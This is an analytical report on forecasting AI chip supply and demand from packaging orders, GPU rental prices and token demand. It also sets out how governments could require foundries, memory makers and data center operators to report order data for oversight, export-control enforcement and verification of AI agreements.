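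The forecast leaves out capital spending because one year's budget pays for capacity that arrives in different years. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend about $600 billion in 2026. Patel's interviewer calculated that this sum would pay a year's rent on nearly 50 GW of capacity, far more than anyone could build that year. Patel explained that much of the money is for later years. Google's budget, for example, includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction for 2027.

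### How much a second signal adds

Suppose packaging orders jump before 80% of accelerations in compute growth and in 40% of other periods. These rates are invented, because there have been too few accelerations to measure them. A forecaster who initially gives an acceleration a 50% chance would expect 50 accelerations in 100 such situations, with orders jumping before 40 of them. Orders would also jump in 20 of the other 50 situations. A jump therefore raises the probability of an acceleration to 40 out of 60, or 67%. If orders don't jump, the probability falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%.

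If a second signal has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it appears in 32 of the 40 cases with an acceleration and 8 of the 20 without, which raises the probability of an acceleration from 67% to 80%. A second report that only repeats the first analyst's estimate would appear in all 60 cases, leaving the probability at 67%. If there is an even chance that the second report is a copy, the probability is 72%.

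The starting probability matters just as much. If an acceleration occurs in only one period in ten, the first signal raises the probability from 10% to 18%, and an independent second one raises it to 31%. A forecast of acceleration based on two good signals would therefore still be wrong more often than right.

Reports about AI supply that look independent often share sources. Most estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, including Epoch AI's, probably come from the same few trade publications, so agreement among them is little more evidence than a single estimate. Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Patel gave about the same range for Anthropic two months earlier and may be one of the sources.

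TSMC's revenue by process, Nvidia's filings and satellite images are better evidence together than separately because different people produce them in different ways. All three signals can still share a cause, such as one large AI developer's excessive optimism.

### Checking against demand

Orders reflect what buyers expect to need, so a forecaster also needs evidence of how heavily installed chips are being used. Rental prices respond fastest. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40%. 2ooks' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a summary of that report, puts the price of a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 the following spring, and adds that on-demand capacity had sold out.

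The rent for an old chip normally falls as better chips arrive. In Patel's example, if buyers can get as many new chips as they want, an H100 rents for $2 an hour in 2024, $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. When they can't, the rent depends on what a customer can earn with the chip, which rises as models improve. An increase in the rent of a three-year-old chip is therefore strong evidence of a shortage.

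Unusually fast declines in rents while orders are rising would warn of a glut. Performance per dollar improves about 49% a year, so with ample supply H100 rents would fall by about a third a year, from $2.35 an hour to about $1.58 after one year. A much faster fall would suggest that owners were struggling to find customers, and chips already on order would keep arriving for a year or more. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If rents for new chips also fell below their cost, buyers would have good reason to cancel orders.

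Rental prices can give false alarms too. Patel says that over 98% of CoreWeave's compute is on contracts of more than three years, so a few customers can move the price of the rest. Prices also depend on the mix of chips. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median posted price of the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 and the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings in each group change monthly, so some of the rise may come from the addition of more expensive models. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes separate indexes for the H100, A100 and B200, which limit this problem.

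Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing 3.4-fold. It estimated capacity by modelling how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run a large open model, then correcting the modelled speeds against 111 real tests. All the Blackwells sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million for very long ones, such as those from coding agents. Its estimates of potential demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The ranges overlap, so they don't show whether a shortage already existed. Token growth also overstates growth in the need for chips when users move to smaller, more efficient models.

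Few companies publish their chip utilization, but rationing is a clue. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' limits run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. Rationing at peak hours doesn't prove that the chips are busy at other times.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Patel calculates that, at the margins last reported in the press, $60 billion of extra revenue would require about $40 billion of compute, or 4 GW at $10 billion per gigawatt per year. If a developer's revenue stopped growing while its compute contracts kept expanding, the mismatch could be visible before any cancellation.

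Evans argued in July, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, that the crunch was temporary because the surge in demand came almost entirely from software development, while a trillion dollars or more of new data centers was on the way. If he is right, the demand signals could all turn at about the same time, since they depend on the same customers. But in October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*.

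### Against trends and expert forecasts

Extending a trend is easy, but the forecast depends on which trend the forecaster picks. In January 2026, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By October, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly chip sales had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over two years, the first rate gives 10.9-fold growth and the second 6.3-fold. The trends measure different things, and the first includes the surge of 2023. Supply data can help a forecaster decide which rate is more plausible for the next two years.

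A sensible forecast for chip sales is the trend or the lowest supply ceiling, whichever is lower. In the 2026 example, this gives 33 million H100e. Falling rents would be a reason to forecast fewer sales, because a supply ceiling assumes that buyers want everything suppliers can make.

Expert forecasts have a mixed record. BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024) examined business leaders' worries about a compute shortage. *Will genAI cause a compute crunch?*, by Exponential View, a partner in the research, concluded that these fears were "not grounded in reality", even with optimistic assumptions about demand. Within two years, cloud companies had sold out of on-demand GPUs. But an H100 cost $2.35 an hour, only slightly more than the $2 that Patel gives for 2024, so the study was less wrong about price than about availability.

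Financial analysts' forecasts differ widely even one year ahead. In October, Goldman Sachs expected TSMC to invest $85 billion in 2027 and UBS expected $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, according to 张. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, so these forecasts imply growth of about 21% to 45% from the midpoint of that plan.

Supply data should help most with forecasts between about six months and two years ahead. Over shorter periods, companies have already announced their spending and most of the chips exist, so extrapolating a simple trend works nearly as well. Over longer periods, suppliers can change their plans. When TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona in July, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

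No published test seems to compare supply data, trends and expert forecasts at each of these horizons. The closest evidence is a single case, in which TSMC's 2023 packaging plan predicted the slower growth of 2024 much better than the 2023 trend did. A forecaster could run this test by recording a forecast from each source every quarter, for six, 12 and 24 months ahead, and scoring them against later estimates of chip sales. Revisions to those estimates would change some of the scores.

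## How governments could use order data for oversight

Outside forecasters estimate TSMC's allocations from its revenue and from leaks. TSMC knows the exact figures, and the memory makers and chip designers know theirs. If a government required these companies to report their figures, it could replace some of the weakest estimates in a compute forecast with company records. Several governments already collect parts of this information, mostly to manage shortages or enforce export controls.

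### What officials could learn

The EU AI Act gives developers extra duties once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 does so at 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Nobody can check this forecast properly because most developers of closed models no longer disclose their training compute.

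A regulator could use chip data to learn how many developers will be able to cross a compute threshold, but this is useful only if the threshold is high enough to exclude most developers. At 30% utilization, about 43,000 H100e can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and Colossus 2 could do it in under three days.

The forecast also matters to the government institutes that test new models. If each model takes one evaluator a year to test, Epoch AI's median scenario, in which the number of models grows from 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 three years later, would require about 68 evaluators. The conservative scenario would require 17 and the aggressive one about 150. Investment in AI hardware is one of the main differences between the scenarios, so an institute that knew how many chips were due for delivery next year could tell earlier which scenario was occurring.

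Developers ask electricity planners for far more power than they will use. If chipmakers sell 33 million H100e worldwide in 2026, those chips will draw about 32 GW. Requests in Texas alone total more than six times that, so most of that power can't be for AI data centers that will open soon.

Public data are much too rough for officials to find undeclared clusters by subtracting the chips at known sites from the chips sold, since Epoch AI's list of sites leaves out roughly half of the world's AI compute. Even with company records that were 99% accurate, if the world has 50 million H100e, 500,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for a training run of about 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Most of that gap would be scattered errors, but it could include a hidden cluster.

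Supplier records help estimate a rival country's capacity only when the rival buys from suppliers that report. China also has its own foundries and memory that its companies stockpiled before US controls, so satellite images like those of Horinger remain necessary.

### Existing powers

| Instrument | What the government receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip questionnaire, 2021 | Demand, stocks and bottlenecks | Voluntary and done once |
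| EU Chips Act | Supply monitoring and alerts | In force since 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP | Duty since August 2025 |
| US reporting on large runs and clusters | Runs above 10^26 FLOP; very large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| US foundry due-diligence rule | Quarterly sales to less-vetted chip designers | In force since 2025, tightened November 2026 |
| US remote-access rule | License applications | In force since November 19, 2026 |
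| EU data center reporting | Yearly energy figures for sites of 500 kW or more | Since 2024 |

The 2021 questionnaire is the closest precedent for a general survey of chip orders. According to the Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), more than 150 companies answered, including nearly every major chipmaker. Buyers' demand for the chips they named was up to 17% higher than in 2019, and their median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply to under five. The main bottleneck was wafer capacity, and the worst shortages were in older types of chips used in cars and medical devices.

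Those figures covered only the products that buyers found hardest to get, so they overstated how low inventories were overall. The department used the results to press Congress for factory subsidies. Leopold (2022) objected in *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data* that the results mostly confirmed known disruptions. The companies expected the shortage to last at least another six months. South Korea's chip exports started falling about seven months after the results came out, and a single survey could not show buyers rebuilding their stocks in the meantime.

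The EU Chips Act was also a response to that shortage. The European Commission and member states monitor the supply chain, and national authorities alert the Commission when they see a risk of serious disruption. But the Commission can demand production data from individual companies only after EU governments declare a crisis. A surge in AI chip orders would not count as a crisis unless it left other industries short of chips.

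The EU AI Act comes closer to using order flow as a warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. According to one of the act's recitals, developers can know before training ends that a model will pass that threshold, because training takes considerable planning, including the upfront allocation of compute. The Commission still gets this information from developers, not from the developers' suppliers.

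The United States required broader reporting for a little over a year. President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The cluster threshold equals about 50,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on whether operations are counted at 8-bit or 16-bit speed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

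A lawsuit can stop even a basic government survey. In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration used emergency powers to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and the agency agreed to drop the survey and destroy the answers it had received.

The newest US power covers rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, requires a license under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to export advanced chips to any data center that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations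 per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100e. In 90 days at 30% utilization, that many chips would perform less than 2×10^24 FLOP, well below either legal threshold for models.

The rule counts linked data centers as one and applies when an operator changes customers after buying the chips. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The US government will therefore learn from license applications who uses a data center's chips, which it never learns from a chip order. But the rule excludes commercial recommendation systems, and the government won't learn from it how much compute OpenAI or Google has.

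### Sophgo: did the order book reveal a hidden buyer?

US rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Evertiq. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo a Huawei front company and says Huawei obtained millions of dies through it in 2023 and 2024.

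Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* puts Sophgo's total at enough silicon for about a million processors with two dies each. If a wafer yielded 50 good dies, that would be about 40,000 wafers. TSMC ships nearly 4 million wafers a quarter, so even if it made all of Sophgo's wafers in one year, they would be about 0.25% of its shipments, too small a share to see in its revenue.

TSMC's internal records contained a better clue, an order from Sophgo for the dies for a million large processors. Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. A reviewer comparing the order with Sophgo's product sales would have had good reason to ask who the dies were for. But the order book would have named only Sophgo, and a teardown connected the dies with Huawei only after TSMC had delivered them. A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in samples of the newer Ascend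 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This suggests that Huawei was still using its stock.

Design-service companies can add another layer between the foundry and the real customer. DIGITIMES reports that companies unable to open an account with TSMC increasingly go through firms such as Alchip and Global Unichip.

The US responded in January 2025 by blacklisting 16 companies, including Sophgo, and changing the rules for foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the earlier rules failed. Foundries had to rely on customers' descriptions of their chips, and contracts could forbid them to inspect a design file. Even with the file, they could struggle to judge how fast the finished chip would be.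 A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

BIS therefore switched to criteria a foundry can verify, mainly the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. It presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on a vetted list or meets other conditions. If a designer meets the conditions but is not on the list, the foundry must send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name, its products and the quantity sold. The foundry also fills in a vetting form, with questions such as whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

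The rule's status soon became unclear. In May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce a related rule on worldwide chip exports, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, wrote in 2026 that this left doubt about whether foundries still had to check designers outside China. The November 2026 rule formally withdrew the worldwide rule but kept the checks, and it gave designers in higher-risk countries fewer ways around the presumption. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026).

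The quarterly reports leave a large gap in data on AI scaling because foundries don't have to report sales to designers on the vetted list. That list started with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon. BIS therefore receives regular figures on newcomers but not on the companies that design most of the world's AI chips.

### A minimal reporting scheme

A government could extend the BIS system to the large chip designers with few new mechanisms. The table below outlines a scheme for clusters large enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run, which means about 40,000 H100e.

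| Who reports | What | How often | What would prompt a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries and packaging firms | Advanced wafers and packages delivered to each designer; allocations for the next four quarters | Quarterly | A little-known designer orders many large dies |
| HBM makers | Stacks delivered to each customer | Quarterly | Memory without matching logic dies |
| AI chip designers | Chips shipped, by model and buyer; unsold stock | Quarterly | Fewer chips than the wafers should yield |
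| Operators with 40,000 H100e or more, counting linked sites | Location, chips installed and main users | Quarterly | Delivered chips not running after two quarters |
| AI developers | Expected FLOP, start date and site of runs above the legal threshold | Before the run starts | A site's compute doesn't fit the declared run |

The scheme would work in four steps:

1. Companies file within a month of the quarter's end, as foundries already do under the BIS rule.
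2. A small unit, bound by the confidentiality rules that statistical agencies follow, converts every filing into H100e and compares the seller's figures with the buyer's.
3. If a gap is larger than normal yields and delays can explain, the unit asks the companies about it. It refers the matter to an enforcement agency only if the answer doesn't hold up.
4. The AI testing institute receives totals for each developer, and the public receives only a world total, one quarter late.

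Suppose a packaging firm reports 5,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia's B300. At 16 packages per wafer and a yield of 95–99%, Nvidia should have 76,000 to 79,200 chips. If Nvidia reports 68,000 shipped or in stock, at least 8,000 are missing, even at the lowest yield. That is 20,000 H100e, about half of what a 10^26 run needs. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as chips still in testing, so the scheme starts by asking for one.

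The reports would arrive early enough to be useful. A wafer delivered on the first day of a quarter would be reported four months later, at least a month before the chips made from it start running.

The scheme would probably have raised questions about Sophgo, because the foundry would have reported many dies and Sophgo would have had few finished chips made from them. It would not have proved who had the dies, because Chinese packaging firms would be outside the system. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are also foreign, so Washington would need Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, or would have to make reporting a condition of using American chipmaking tools.

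### Checking an agreement to limit AI development

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who favors regulating AI through compute, compares chips with nuclear materials in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes a registry with a unique ID for each advanced chip, records of every change of owner, and random audits. Countries that refused inspection would lose access to the chips.

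With such records, inspectors could detect early that a country was accumulating more chips than an agreement allowed, because a hidden leading-edge fab would take years to build. They couldn't detect a developer moving chips it already has from serving users to training a larger model, because that requires no new orders. An agreement that limited training runs would therefore need checks on how companies use their chips. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the work itself.

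Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, or if better algorithms or training across many scattered sites reduced the need for huge clusters. Training across sites is a real possibility, since Microsoft plans to link its data centers, but an inspector could still count the chips at each one.

### Objections to collecting the data

Chip companies would object that their order books are among their most valuable secrets. When TSMC answered the 2021 questionnaire, it said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. An official who saw Nvidia's allocations for the coming year could trade on them, and a leak could move several companies' share prices in a day. Governments already handle comparable secrets, such as unpublished inflation figures and merger filings, and BIS receives some foundry data. Customers outside the United States would have the added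 worry that the agency reading their orders might favor their American competitors.

Sharing order data can also help suppliers fix prices. US prosecutors fined several memory makers, including Samsung and Hynix, for fixing prices in the early 2000s. Having companies report to the government rather than to each other would remove most of this risk, but publishing totals could bring some of it back. Three companies make nearly all HBM, so each could subtract its own output from a published total and learn the combined output of the other two. A world total that combines all kinds of AI chips would reveal less.

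Smuggling and resale are harder to deal with because they happen after the last reported sale. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licenses. Records of the first buyer would not stop this, but they would give investigators an upper bound on the number of missing chips and a place to start. They would not cover chips stockpiled before reporting began.

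Companies would also adjust to stay below whatever threshold a government chose. A developer could plan a run of 9×10^25 FLOP, or an operator could split a cluster between two subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster has already advised data center operators to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule on linked sites limits this kind of splitting, and supplier reports limit it further, because chips missing from an operator's filing still appear in the chip designer's.

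Critics could reasonably worry about the power the scheme would give the state. Belfield wants access to large numbers of chips to depend on compliance with regulation, which would let a government decide who may build frontier AI. A government that only knew who held the chips would have less power than one that issued permits, but it could still use the list to put pressure on a company it disliked. Because the supply chain is concentrated, it is easy to control as well as to monitor. A law could restrict the data to named purposes and require the agency to delete old filings, and the law itself could expire unless legislators renewed it, but these protections would do little under a government willing to ignore them.

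### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the main academic case for monitoring chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes their argument that compute is unusually easy to govern because governments can detect it, deny access to it and count it, and because so few companies produce it. Akimitsu also measures this market concentration with an index that reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

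| Market | Concentration index |
|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |

A few reports from suppliers would therefore cover much more of the market than reports from the same number of AI developers.

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), accepts that compute is easy to count but doubts that it measures risk. She argues that the relationship between training compute and capability is uncertain and keeps changing. Small recent models outperform much larger old ones, and techniques such as distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) and longer reasoning during use improve models while adding little training compute. A fixed threshold would therefore catch harmless models and miss dangerous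 ones.

Evidence since then has mostly supported Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more compute when answering brings especially large gains on complex reasoning. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so a rule based on training FLOP would have ranked GPT-4.5, the less capable model, as the greater concern. Epoch AI concluded from its forecast that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), found that a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far would cover a fairly stable number of models each year.

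Advocates of compute thresholds reasonably reply that regulators need some measure available before training. Belfield points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or released it. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, not to decide which safety measures a developer must take. False alarms are tolerable if the follow-up testing takes few resources, but misses are more serious, and Hooker's examples are mostly misses.

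Her objections apply less to order data than to thresholds for individual models. Chip counts include the compute that developers use for experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users, all of which a training threshold can leave out. But they don't reflect better algorithms, and they don't show whether a developer is working on dangerous capabilities or generating videos.

### The 2026 pacing proposals

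AI developers' recent proposals for slowing progress rely on measures of the model instead of its hardware. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic shared his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that developers could easily game perplexity and that using it would push them toward reinforcement learning, which it barely registers.

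Choosing a model-based measure makes sense, because a limit on chips alone would have missed the 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss. But outsiders can't easily verify perplexity, because the developer runs the test, and OpenAI ran it on a sample of its own private code. Chip deliveries leave records at several companies that have no stake in the developer's score.

Regulators could check developers' reports of model progress against suppliers' records of compute. If a developer reported that its models were improving slowly while suppliers' records showed its compute tripling, an inspector would have a specific reason to ask how the developer was using the new chips. Anthropic has proposed that developers report how they divide their compute. Those reports would help answer the question, and a government could compare them with chip deliveries.
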